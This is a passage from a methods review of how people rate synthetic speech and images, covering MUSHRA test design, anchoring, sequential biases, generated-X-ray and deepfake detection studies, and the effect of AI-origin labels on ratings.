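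*Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis* (2018), which tested voices for Amazon, had already left out the low anchor because no sample was guaranteed to be worse than every system in the test. For example, a muffled human voice may be unpleasant but still sound more natural than a clear synthetic one.

### Two changes to the test

*Rethinking MUSHRA* proposes two changes. One removes the labelled reference and keeps only the hidden copy, so that listeners have nothing to match the samples against. The other gives listeners a scoresheet on which they count faults such as mispronunciations, unnatural pauses and skipped words, and rate liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100. A formula then combines these answers into one score.

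For each language, the table shows results for the system that scored highest in the standard test. New groups of listeners rated each version. The first change had about 100 listeners per language, and each version with a scoresheet had 20.

| Version | VITS, Hindi | Human, Hindi | Gap | ST2, Tamil | Human, Tamil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 67.65 | 84.18 | 16.5 | 71.38 | 85.22 | 13.8 |
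| No labelled reference | 68.75 | 76.39 | 7.6 | 76.64 | 78.69 | 2.1 |
| Scoresheet | 75.62 | 90.87 | 15.3 | 88.82 | 94.61 | 5.8 |
| Both changes | 85.68 | 88.63 | 3.0 | 91.10 | 95.99 | 4.9 |

Removing the label more than halved the gap between the human recording and VITS in Hindi, mostly because the human recording's score fell by almost eight points, while VITS gained only about one. In the standard test, being recognisable seems to have raised the human recording's score more than being different lowered the score for VITS. In Tamil, the two effects were about equal.

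The scoresheet reduced the spread of the ratings by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Part of this is automatic, because every listener's answers go through the same formula. But the scoresheet also made systems easier to tell apart in Hindi, where the difference between VITS and FastSpeech 2 grew relative to the spread, from about 0.16 to 0.26 standard deviations. The spread didn't shrink much in English, where the researchers tested only the combined version. The scoresheet also nearly doubled the time listeners needed. And because the researchers chose the weights in the formula, the score partly reflects their view of how much a skipped word matters compared with a dull voice.

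They prefer the combined version because it places the systems closest to the human recording, in line with the direct comparisons. It did so in Hindi, but in Tamil the gap was smaller when they only removed the label. Neither change put ST2 ahead of the human recording, although listeners had preferred ST2 in the direct comparisons.

### Should a human recording be the ceiling?

For a codec, the original recording belongs at the top of the scale, because no copy can be more faithful than the original. For synthetic speech, whether a human recording belongs there depends on what listeners are asked to rate. If they rate how pleasant a voice is, or how well it suits an audiobook, a synthetic voice can easily be better than a bored speaker recorded in a poor studio. But listeners can't rate it higher if they must give the human recording 100.

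When listeners rate realism, the human recording is genuine by definition. A system's output can't be more genuine, but it can seem so, as StyleGAN2's White faces did in Miller and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can discover such hyperrealism only if listeners don't know which sample is real and are free to give the real one a low score.

The ITU's exclusion rule makes this harder. It would discard as unreliable a Tamil listener who honestly prefers ST2 and gives the human recording an 85 for one sentence in five. *Rethinking MUSHRA* applied increasingly strict versions of the rule to its Hindi ratings. The ranking stayed the same, but the human recording's score rose and the systems' scores fell, because the rule had removed some of the listeners who disagreed with its assumption that the human recording is best.

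It makes sense to include human speech without labelling it or fixing its score. The ITU warns that a MUSHRA result may be invalid if most scores are between 80 and 100, so the method was not meant for systems nearly as good as the original.

### Labels on the scale

The labels beside a scale are supposed to give its numbers a fixed meaning. By these labels, ST2's score of 71.38 in Tamil is "good" and the human recording's 85.22 is "excellent". *Rethinking MUSHRA* treats it as an improvement that more systems score "excellent" in its new versions of the test. But higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and listeners may not all use the labels in the same way.

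Torcoli and colleagues ran the same test of damaged audio in Germany and the United States, with the same software and headphones. The American listeners rated the muffled anchors about 6 to 12 points higher. Torcoli and colleagues suggest that the two groups understood the quality labels differently. This is plausible, but the groups gave almost identical scores for one kind of damage, in which parts of the sound's spectrum are missing. A simple difference in what "poor" means should have affected those scores too. The final results come from only 14 listeners in Germany and 12 in the United States, so personal differences could also explain part of the gap.

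Removing the labels from the scale doesn't solve the problem. Balyka and Zieliński (2025), in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests using labeled and unlabeled graphic scales*, tested more than 120 listeners with and without labels and found that how the samples were spread over the range of quality distorted the scale more than the labels did. In a review of such biases, Zieliński advises researchers not to draw conclusions about quality from the label beside a score. By that advice, the Tamil result supports the claim that ST2 scored below the human recording in that test, but not that its speech is merely "good".

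### Practice examples

Practice examples teach raters the task, but they also suggest which answers the researchers expect. A rater who is shown a portrait with melted hands as an example of a 1 may give 1s only to portraits that are just as bad. If the only flaw in the example is a blurred earring, the same rater will probably give many more 1s.

*Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) found that using the word "anchors" in training can matter. Two groups of eight students trained with the same sounds, including the two muffled MUSHRA anchors. The trainer called the muffled samples "anchors" in one group and never used the word in the other.

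In the test that followed, most trials compared the anchors with samples that had other kinds of damage, which made the anchors easy to recognise. But in some trials all the samples were muffled to different degrees, so the anchors didn't stand out. The group that had learned the word rated the anchors more than 10 points lower when they stood out. The other group rated them about the same in both situations, as did a larger group of experienced listeners. The two small groups had only eight people each, but the effect makes sense. Listeners who know a sample is the anchor know it is supposed to be bad, and can place it at the bottom without listening closely. Dick and colleagues advise trainers to play the samples without naming them.

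Online tests sometimes go further and require the expected answer. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) gave untrained listeners a practice trial that they could pass only by rating the reference highest and the anchor lowest. Listeners had three attempts and got feedback when they failed. In a pilot study, people found a muffled anchor hard to compare with the artifacts of the tested codecs, so Lechler and colleagues replaced it with speech from an ordinary codec at a very low bit rate.

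The method's scores were repeatable. Scores from a second run months later correlated with the first at 0.98 on the recruitment site Prolific and 0.99 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk's scores were slightly more repeatable but agreed less with those of in-house experts, correlating at about 0.90, compared with 0.95 for Prolific. A practice trial that requires listeners to rate the original highest is reasonable for codecs, but in a test of synthetic speech it would teach them that a human voice must always score highest.

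### Automatic scores that raters can see

Some annotation tools could save time by showing an automatic score before the rater answers, such as "Predicted realism: 4.5" above the portrait of the woman at the window. This score is much closer to the wheel of fortune than an anchor sample is, but it looks far more relevant than a number from a spin. It should therefore have a stronger effect, since *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found weaker effects for less informative anchors. However, people who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected, and a rater can examine the portrait, while participants in the wheel experiment couldn't look up the answer about the United Nations.

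The danger is greatest when researchers use the ratings to check the same automatic metric. Suppose the displayed score pulls each rating a fraction a of the way towards itself:

final rating = (1 − a) × rater's own rating + a × displayed score

If the metric is useless, its scores are unrelated to the raters' own ratings. But if both vary equally, the correlation between the metric and the final ratings will be:

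r = a / √(a² + (1 − a)²)

The useless metric appears to have a correlation of 0.24 with human judgment when the pull is 0.2, and 0.49 when the pull is 0.36, which is as strong as in the wheel experiment.

Researchers can measure the pull by randomising the displayed score, for example by adding one point to the real score for half the raters and subtracting one for the other half. The displayed scores then differ by 2 points between the groups, so if their average ratings differ by 0.4, the pull is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Researchers could add a group that sees no score to test whether the display also changes ratings in other ways.

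The simplest precaution is to collect the rating before showing the score. Putting the score on one page and the question on the next is probably not enough, because a page break made little or no difference in the metastudy.

### Keeping anchors or leaving them out

The main argument for anchor samples is that they could put separate studies on a shared scale. Lechler and colleagues use them this way because they think untrained listeners can handle at most six samples at once, so a larger comparison has to be split into several tests. They set the reference to 100 in every test, set the anchor to its average across the tests, and rescale the other scores to fit. The ITU's standard warns against using additional anchors to rescale results between tests.

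Zieliński's experiment shows why rescaling can fail. The original and the 3.5 kHz anchor had nearly the same scores in both sets, so matching them would leave the 27-point difference in the middle of the scale almost unchanged. Two fixed points can correct a scale that listeners have shifted or stretched evenly, but not one they have stretched unevenly. Anchors in the middle would help, but each would take the place of a system that could have been tested.

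Leaving anchors out is easiest to justify when nobody can make a suitable one. A muffled recording does little to help listeners rate a robotic voice, and a blurred photograph would be no more help in rating a portrait of someone with a six-fingered hand. Extra samples also cost money and tire the raters.

But researchers can use anchors to detect a shift even when the anchors don't prevent it. Zieliński could measure the bias only because the same samples appeared in both sets. Researchers who include a few familiar items in every study, without naming them or fixing their scores, can check whether the ratings of those items have moved. If they have, whatever moved them may also explain a difference between two systems rated in separate studies.

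## How does the previous item affect the next judgment?

Two raters can see the same 20 portraits, including the anchor samples, in different orders. One might see the woman at the window right after a portrait with melted hands, and the other right after a flawless photograph. The preceding image can raise or lower the rating each gives her portrait.

In a contrast effect, a judgment moves away from the previous item, so a portrait looks more realistic after an image of a person with melted hands. In assimilation, a judgment moves towards what came before, often the rater's own last answer. Someone who has just pressed 1 may be more inclined to press 2 than 4. Both effects can happen at once, because the melted hands make the next portrait look more realistic while the low rating the rater gave that image lowers the next rating.

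### Separating the two effects

Psychologists estimate the two effects with a regression:

Rₜ = b₀ + b₁Sₜ + b₂Rₜ₋₁ + b₃Sₜ₋₁ + error

Rₜ is the rater's current rating and Rₜ₋₁ the previous one. Sₜ and Sₜ₋₁ are the values of the current and previous items, which researchers usually take from other people's average ratings. The constant b₀ sets the rater's general level. The other coefficients mean:

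- b₁ is how much the rating rises when the current item is one point better.
- b₂ is how much it rises when the rater gave the previous item one point more, for a previous item of the same value. A positive b₂ indicates assimilation to the last answer.
- b₃ is how much it changes when the previous item was one point better, for the same previous rating. A negative b₃ indicates contrast.

*Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) applied this to attractiveness ratings. Twenty-five female students rated 80 men's faces from 1 to 8, going through the set twice in random order. On average, b₁ was 1.09, b₂ was 0.21 and b₃ was −0.23.

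These effects nearly cancel. A previous face that is one point more attractive lowers the next rating by 0.23 through contrast. But that face also gets a rating about 1.09 points higher, which raises the next rating by 0.21 × 1.09, or 0.23. A researcher who compared only the ratings given after attractive and unattractive faces would find almost no difference. The previous trial still matters when a rater's opinion is unusual. If someone rates a face two points higher than expected from its value, the regression predicts that the next rating will be about 0.4 higher.

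However, the same cancellation could occur if the previous face and answer had no effect but the rater's standards drifted between generous and severe stretches. A rating that was high for a particular face would then be a sign of a generous stretch, so the next rating would probably be high as well. The regression would give a positive b₂ and a b₃ of −b₁b₂, which is −0.23, the same as the published value. The regression alone therefore can't show that one trial influences the next.

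Better evidence comes from experiments that separate the effect of the previous item from that of the previous answer. Huang and colleagues describe one by Pegors and colleagues, in which people alternately rated how dark a person's hair was and how attractive a face was. Attractiveness ratings moved towards the previous rating, even though it was for hair, and away from the attractiveness of the previous face. Drift can't easily explain that contrast, because people hadn't rated the previous face for attractiveness. In *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, Kramer and Pustelnik used a separate task for each effect. In one, people saw the preceding face without having to respond to it.

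Huang and colleagues also ran variations of their experiment. The coefficients below appear to be in standard deviations instead of rating points, which is why the contrast for faces is −0.11 here.

| What people rated | Effect of the previous rating | Effect of the previous item |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Ringtones | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Faces, with feedback after each answer | 0.14 | −0.07 |
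| Faces, with spoken answers | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Faces, each preceded by a ringtone | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Ringtones, each preceded by a face | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The feedback, shown for 0.8 seconds, was the face's average rating from other people. Both effects were weaker with feedback. Huang and colleagues write that it eliminated the contrast, but the remaining contrast was still just significant in their own test. The pull of the last answer seemed weaker when people spoke their answers instead of pressing a key, as would be expected if people tend to press the same key again, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

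In the last two rows, hearing a ringtone didn't make the next face look plainer or prettier, but people's rating of the face still moved toward the rating they had given the ringtone. Contrast therefore seems to occur only between items of the same kind, while assimilation can cross from sound to vision. A passing good mood could also raise both ratings, so some of that assimilation may again be drift.

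### When the previous item attracts or repels

Many vision researchers think the previous item can attract judgments as well as repel them. They call this attraction serial dependence and suggest that it steadies perception, since what we saw a moment ago is usually still there.

Marini, Sutherland and colleagues (2026), in *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases*, tested when one face attracts the rating of the next and when it repels it. On every trial, people rated the trustworthiness of two computer-generated faces in turn, from 1 to 7. The faces showed three identities, each varied in small steps from very untrustworthy to very trustworthy. One group of 25 people saw the first face for one second, and another 25 saw it for nine. A positive number in the table means that the rating of the second face moved towards the first face.

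| Time the first face was visible | All trials | Same identity | Different identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | +0.04 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| 9 seconds | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.13 |

Judgments shifted toward the previous face after a brief look at it and away from it after a long look. They also shifted toward the previous face when both faces had the same identity and away from it when the identities differed, although the same-identity shift (+0.13) could be due to chance. A second pair of experiments gave similar overall results (+0.05 and −0.10), and the shift toward the previous face after a one-second look faded as the two faces appeared further apart on the screen. Marini and colleagues take this as evidence that people weren't merely repeating their answers out of habit, since such a habit shouldn't depend on where a face appears. But people rated both faces, so the experiment doesn't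 fully separate the effect of seeing the first face from the effect of rating it.

Similarity mattered in another way in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023), where the previous picture had a detectable effect on ratings within sets of similar pictures but not within a varied set. People rated 75 pictures for beauty, then rated them again in the same order and in a scrambled one. If neighbouring pictures affect ratings, the ratings should change more when the order is scrambled. Scrambling did not increase the changes for a varied set of animals, objects, people and scenes, and the regression found neither assimilation nor contrast. For 75 photographs of one model in one outfit, scrambling increased the variance of the changes by about 12%, and both effects appeared, though the contrast was tiny. Sunsets fell in between, with assimilation but no clear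 contrast.

The 2018 and 2026 experiments and the work on beauty all concern social or aesthetic judgments, not realism. If realism ratings behave similarly, the previous item is more likely to bias them in a study of portraits than in one that mixes portraits with landscapes and food. When portraits of different people are each shown for several seconds, ratings might shift away from the previous portrait's rating. When several generators' versions of the same portrait are shown briefly one after another, ratings might shift toward the previous one, which would make the generators look more alike than they are.

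*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined three text datasets labelled by online workers and found that there, too, a poor item could raise or lower the next score.

### The mammogram experiment

For *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*, Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN on real breast X-rays and used it to generate 20 loops of 147 images each. Neighbouring images in a loop were nearly identical, but tissue texture and the size and position of tumours changed gradually around the loop. A morph unit is one step around the loop.

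An observer saw an image for half a second, followed by a second of visual noise. Another image from the same loop of images then appeared, and the observer used arrow keys to move through the loop until the image matched the one they remembered. Eighty people without medical training took part, and the researchers excluded three who never adjusted the image.

The matches were off by 17.26 morph units on average. The preceding image shifted them towards itself by up to 2.77 units, about a sixth of that average error, and the image two trials back shifted them by 1.38. The image three trials back had no detectable effect.

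As a check, Ren and colleagues calculated the apparent effect of the next image, which observers hadn't yet seen. They found a modest bias where there should have been none, so some of the measured pull from earlier images may be a statistical artefact. The two preceding images had significantly larger effects than this bias.

Observers in this experiment matched shapes and textures rather than rating realism. The result shows that one generated image can distort the memory or perception of the next, even when observers give no numerical rating that they could repeat. It doesn't show that a convincing mammogram makes the next one look more convincing. Ren and colleagues also caution that it doesn't establish an effect in clinical practice, where radiologists look for disease and often view images for longer and at higher resolution.

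### Position in the sequence

An item's position in the sequence affects its rating, regardless of which item came just before it. Raters who haven't yet seen the range of quality are safer starting near the middle of the scale.

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, used circles of five sizes to measure how the previous item affects the next judgment. Each of 240 online workers saw the five circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. They couldn't change earlier answers. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

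Scores for circles of different sizes were closer together early in the sequence than later. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, while the largest scored somewhat higher.

In another experiment, workers rated the five largest of ten circles in the second half of a sequence. Workers who had seen the five smallest circles in the first half gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10, while those who had already seen the same large circles gave them 6.78. The other items in the study again affected the ratings, but here the effect built up as the rater saw them.

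Wang and Pananjady propose a simple model of the process:

score = r / (t + 1)

Here t is the item's position and r is its rank among the items so far, counted from the worst. The first item always gets 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 or 2/3. If every order is equally likely, these scores have the smallest squared error of any available guess at an item's final rank.

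Sensible guesses can still produce a wrong ranking. Suppose five portraits have true ranks of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, in order of appearance, with 5 the best. Their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33, so the last portrait scores lower than the first although it is better. Fifty workers saw circles whose sizes followed the same order. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had rated the two in the wrong order.

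The correction reverses the calculation by multiplying each score by t + 1, finding the nearest possible rank and inserting the item there among the earlier ones. The last portrait scored 0.33, and 0.33 × 6 is about 2, so it ranks second from the bottom. Inserting it there, just above the first portrait, restores the true order.

The method assumes that there is one true ranking, that raters compare each item with all the earlier ones, and that their errors are independent. It doesn't account for any influence from the previous score. The basic version also assumes that raters begin with no idea of the range, which wasn't true even for circles. Workers had seen some shapes in the instructions and knew how big their screens were, so they gave different scores to different circles even when those circles came first.

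Wang and Pananjady allow for such knowledge by assuming the rater has already seen n₀ items, which changes the denominator to n₀ + t + 1. A large n₀ means almost no correction. On the main data from 240 workers, the uncorrected scores already ranked the circles well and the method overcorrected, especially with a small n₀. The method improved the rankings in the other two experiments when n₀ was suitable. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as an aid to judgment, not a replacement for the original scores. Raters of portraits have seen thousands of photographs, so a realism study might need little correction, but researchers would have to measure n₀ for that task.

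### Learning, feedback and fatigue

Ratings can also change during a session because raters learn or get tired, regardless of which portrait came immediately before. Noticing that generated earrings often blend into the hair should raise a rater's sensitivity (d'), while a tired rater may stop checking earrings, which should lower it.

Learning is easy to confuse with the early bunching of scores, because in both cases later ratings separate good items from bad ones more clearly. A researcher could tell them apart by giving some raters pairwise comparisons early and late in the session. A rater who is only unsure how to use the scale should choose the better portrait equally well both times.

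Feedback is useful in training because it can teach raters which clues to trust. But it also gives them an answer between trials, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so carry-over effects may differ between studies with and without feedback.

Fatigue doesn't always change the average rating. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 people gave 1,840 ratings of spoken responses, and trial number had no detectable effect. This is evidence against a steady drift up or down, though the average could stay level while raters became less careful. The direction of any drift is also hard to predict. When people in Pombo and colleagues' experiments saw images again, their ratings of sunsets fell by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of the fashion photographs rose by about 0.1.

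### What random order can and cannot remove

When people don't rate items in random order, it is hard to detect whether one rating influences the next. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, found that more than 70% of users on two rating websites tended to follow high ratings with high ones and low ratings with low ones. After the researchers shuffled each user's ratings, fewer than half showed this pattern. The researchers attribute the pattern to anchoring, but users had chosen the order themselves. A horror fan who rates six horror films in a row will produce a run of high ratings without any anchoring.

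If each rater gets a separate random order, every portrait follows good and bad ones about equally often. Suppose the previous picture shifts each rating by 0.3 points, up or down with equal probability. Across 25 raters with separate orders, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical error in a portrait's average is 0.3/√25 = 0.06. If all 25 share one random order, they all see the portrait after the same picture, so its average is off by the full 0.3.

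When all raters see the items in the same order, their ratings can look more reliable because they all make the same error. If each rater sees a different order, the errors differ and show up as disagreement. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) suggests that this may partly explain the differences between people who scored texts for subjectivity. One of them had noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

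Randomizing the order doesn't restore the full gaps between items' average scores. In Wang and Pananjady's model with five items, the best and worst items score 0.83 and 0.17 when rated last, but 0.71 and 0.29 on average over all positions. The averages rank the items correctly, but the early ratings shrink the difference between them. Practice items that cover the whole range, as in MUSHRA training, can reduce this effect.

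Counterbalancing sets the order of items by plan instead of at random. For four portraits, researchers could use the orders ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA, each for a quarter of the raters. Across the four orders, every portrait appears once in each position and once immediately after each of the others. This balances position and predecessor exactly. Random orders balance them only approximately, and the difference matters most in small studies. Using all possible orders, as Wang and Pananjady did, also balances longer sequences of items, but ten items would need 3,628,800 orders. Counterbalancing can't balance the previous ratings, because the raters choose those.

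Breaks mainly reduce fatigue. They also give the influence of the last few items time to fade, but a break after every 50 portraits reduces this influence only for the first one or two portraits after it. The rater's sense of the range will probably last through the break.

Repeating items shows how much a rater's answers vary, but doesn't by itself remove the effect of the previous item. If the portrait of the woman at the window gets a 4 after an image with melted hands and a 3 after a photograph, averaging the two ratings reduces that effect. Repeating the whole set in the same order would hide the effect, because each portrait would follow the same image both times.

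Raters may also remember their first answer. When Pombo and colleagues had people rate pictures twice, the standard deviation of the change was 0.24 points with a single picture, 0.64 with sets of mostly nine pictures, and 0.91 with 75. They estimate that memory had little effect on the variation with nine or more pictures, although larger sets also left more time between the two ratings. Raters will therefore look more consistent when a portrait is repeated almost immediately than when it is repeated after many others.

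## How do instructions and beliefs about origin affect judgments?

In an experiment published in *Radiology*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) showed 17 radiologists from six countries the same X-rays twice, first without their knowing that some were generated and then with that knowledge. Half of the 264 images were real. ChatGPT made 77 of the generated images, which showed chests, spines and limbs. RoentGen, a Stanford model that generates chest X-rays, made the other 55.

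The radiologists began with the 77 ChatGPT images and 77 real ones. They rated each image's technical quality and gave a diagnosis, and the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were generated before being told so. The researchers then told all the radiologists that some images were generated and had them label each one as real or generated. Their average accuracy was 75%. On another set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, average accuracy was 70%.

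### Why accuracy didn't rise from 41% to 75%

Unlike the 75%, which is a share of correct labels, the 41% is a share of radiologists. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* confuses the two, reporting that uninformed radiologists correctly identified fake images only 41% of the time, a rate nobody measured. A radiologist who recognised a single generated wrist would count once towards the 41%, as would one who recognised all 77 generated images.

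The two figures also have different baselines. Someone who labels images at random will get about half of them right, but hardly anyone would say by chance that a hospital's X-rays came from ChatGPT. So 41% isn't worse than guessing here, though it would be if it were an accuracy.

All 17 radiologists might have been able to tell most of the images apart from the start. The ten who didn't suggest AI could have blamed the odd-looking bones on image processing, or not thought them worth mentioning. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the group didn't know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, so they had little reason to suggest it. The share who did suggest AI, 41%, therefore depends on what the radiologists knew about AI as well as on what they saw.

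To measure the effect of the announcement, researchers would need to collect the same type of rating before and after it. They could ask how unusual each image looks and check whether the generated ones get higher ratings, since asking "real or generated?" would reveal that some images may be generated. They would also need new images for the second round, because the radiologists in Tordjman and colleagues' study had already seen all 154 images once before labelling them.

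RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, gives individual accuracies of 58% to 92% for the ChatGPT set. Accuracy didn't correlate with years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40. But with 17 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

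Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, were significantly more accurate than the other specialists, which makes sense because many of the clues were in the bones. Hall (2026) reports in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* that the most common clue was overly smooth bone (47% of cases), followed by uniform grain (35%). Four AI models also labelled the ChatGPT set. GPT-4o, which had made the images, was 85% accurate and GPT-5 was 83%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60%.

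### Noticing fakes without a warning

Video studies also suggest that people rarely notice fakes when nobody has mentioned them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who saw a deepfake (a video altered or made by AI) of the actor Tom Cruise without a warning were no more likely than others to report anything out of the ordinary. Another group learned that "at least one" of five videos was a deepfake. Only one was, and 78.4% of the group failed to identify it as the only fake.

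That result understates how well participants did, because anyone who chose more than one video counted as a failure, even if their choices included the deepfake. The wording "at least one" allowed multiple choices, and the figures imply that about 45% of participants made them. Among those who chose just one video, 39.3% chose the right one, almost twice the 20% expected from guessing.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, describe an experiment in which people answered questions about how likeable a video was and were only then asked whether the person in it was real. Their accuracy was 51%. In Josephs, Fosco and Oliva's *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, people who were looking for fakes from the start were about 73% accurate on clips from the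 same collection. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different clips and Josephs and colleagues gave feedback after each answer.

### The expected share of generated items

Once raters know that some items are generated, their answers should depend on how many they expect. If a rater learns that only 20 of the next 100 portraits are generated, she should need stronger evidence before calling one generated, because most of the slightly odd-looking ones will be real photographs.

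Signal detection theory gives the best position for her criterion (c), the cut-off beyond which she answers "generated". Suppose that real and generated portraits both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that she wants to make as few errors as possible. If a portrait's impression lies x standard deviations on the artificial side of the midpoint, it is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a generated portrait as from a real one. Allowing for the share of each kind, "generated" is the better answer when

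e^(d'x) × P(generated) / P(real) > 1

Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln(P(real) / P(generated)) / d'

If half the portraits are generated, the logarithm is zero, so the best criterion is also zero. If 20% are generated and d' is 1, the best criterion is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is a strong bias towards answering "real". The table shows the results for a rater with a d' of 1 who always uses the best criterion.

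| Share of items generated | Best c | Generated items detected | Real items called generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.39 | 97% | 81% |
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 19% | 3% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. When 20% of the items are generated, a sensible rater misses four out of five of them and is right 81% of the time overall, barely better than the 80% they would get by answering "real" every time. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove that people can't see the difference.

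The formula also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If an insurer considers paying out on a generated X-ray four times as bad as questioning a real one, this offsets the 4-to-1 odds and the best criterion is zero again.

Josephs and colleagues tested how much people's judgments change when fakes are less common. They assigned 180 people to a test in which half of the videos were fake and another 180 to one in which 20% were. The group that saw fewer fakes detected 55% of them, compared with 73% in the other group, and called 16% of the real videos fake, compared with 28%. Its d' was only slightly lower (1.19 versus 1.29), a difference that could be due to chance, but its criterion was higher (0.48 versus −0.01), meaning that people were less willing to call a video fake.

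For a d' of 1.19, the criterion that maximizes accuracy is about 1.16, so people moved roughly two fifths of the way. They were right 78% of the time, and would have scored 80% by answering "real" to everything. But their hourly pay didn't depend on their answers, and they may have thought their job was to catch fakes. Stopping short was reasonable if they considered missing a fake worse than a false alarm.

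These people could learn the share from the feedback. In one of Groh and colleagues' experiments, participants got no feedback and didn't know the share. They judged 20 political speeches, of which either 20% or 80% were fabricated, and the share had no significant effect on how well they told real speeches from fabricated ones. This is consistent with the idea that the expected share matters rather than the true one, although the result concerns accuracy, not the criterion.

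In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues told participants that "about half" of 109 faces were generated, though all were photographs of real people. On average, the 145 people in the analysis judged 44% of the faces fake. Because none were fake, these answers reflect only people's general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" and the features they took for signs of a fake.

Participants don't seem to have kept count to make half their answers "fake", because they were no more likely to answer "fake" late in the session than early. The share of faces they judged fake also varied widely, from roughly 12% to 64%. The experiment had no group that was told a different share, so it can't show how many faces people would have judged fake if the researchers had said "a few" were.

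### Suspicion in tests and in ordinary viewing

A balanced real-or-generated test makes people more suspicious than usual because it asks whether each item is fake and includes many fakes. Someone looking through a friend's holiday photographs is not asking that question and expects few fakes. Ivory and colleagues found that participants leaned towards answering "real" even in a test, and they think this lean is probably stronger in daily life. Balanced tests therefore probably overestimate how often people detect fakes in ordinary viewing. They could underestimate it on a website where most pictures are generated, because visitors who know this should be more suspicious than people taking a balanced test.

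Raters can also start a test too suspicious and then adjust. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) analysed the first ten answers of 15,205 people and found that participants initially called images fake 63% of the time, but that this tendency weakened after a few images. A short test may therefore record more suspicion than a long one with the same images.

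People's reports of their own leanings are a poor substitute for measuring them. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked two groups which answer they preferred when they couldn't decide, and 70% of one group and 89% of the other chose "AI-generated". But the second group had correctly labelled only 39.6% of the generated images, compared with 59.5% of all images. They must have done much better on the real ones, so their answers leaned towards "real". Both results can be true, since people may seldom have felt undecided, but the questionnaire alone would have given the wrong direction for their overall leaning.

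The mix of training examples could also suggest to raters what share of images is generated. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts saw 50 generated images and only seven real ones during training. Their criterion then shifted by 0.12 towards "generated", but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), so the uneven mix had no clear effect on how readily they called an image generated.

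### Labels on individual items

Researchers can also tell raters, truthfully or not, where an item came from. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues randomly labelled AI-generated paintings "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the paintings higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labelled "human-created". Because the labels were random, differences between the paintings can't explain the higher ratings.

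In *Algorithms, Architecture, aaand Action*, Lu's student survey of 34 people, respondents gave higher ratings for creativity and emotional impact to film set designs they believed were human-made. This belief may have raised the ratings, but respondents may also have decided that the better designs must be human-made.

Labels have similar effects on ratings of faces. Makowski and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought faces were generated rated them as less attractive and less trustworthy. Trust fell even when the faces were real photographs. In another experiment, mentioning that some of the faces were generated lowered the average trustworthiness rating of all of them. When nobody mentions AI, people can trust generated faces more than real ones, as they did in Nightingale and Farid's study.

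*Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* summarises similar findings by Califano and Spence on pictures of food. People generally preferred generated pictures to photographs, but the preference was weaker when they knew which were generated.

A video can still influence people who have been told it is fake. In an experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a video and judged whether a woman called Amelia Palmer was guilty. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5% thought she was. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced this to 56%. The warning had a significant effect on ratings of guilt, but whether the video was really a deepfake did not. Participants were judging the woman's guilt rather than the video's realism, and people can recognise a fake but still suspect that it depicts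 something true.

### Seeing a flaw or withholding approval

An "AI" label can lower a rating by changing the quality a rater perceives or only the approval they state. Suppose a rater gives the portrait of the woman at the window a 4 without a label and a 3 with one. The label may have led the rater to look harder and find the earring that blends into the hair. Or the rater may see exactly the same picture but not want to praise a machine, or may think a picture is worth less if nobody worked on it.

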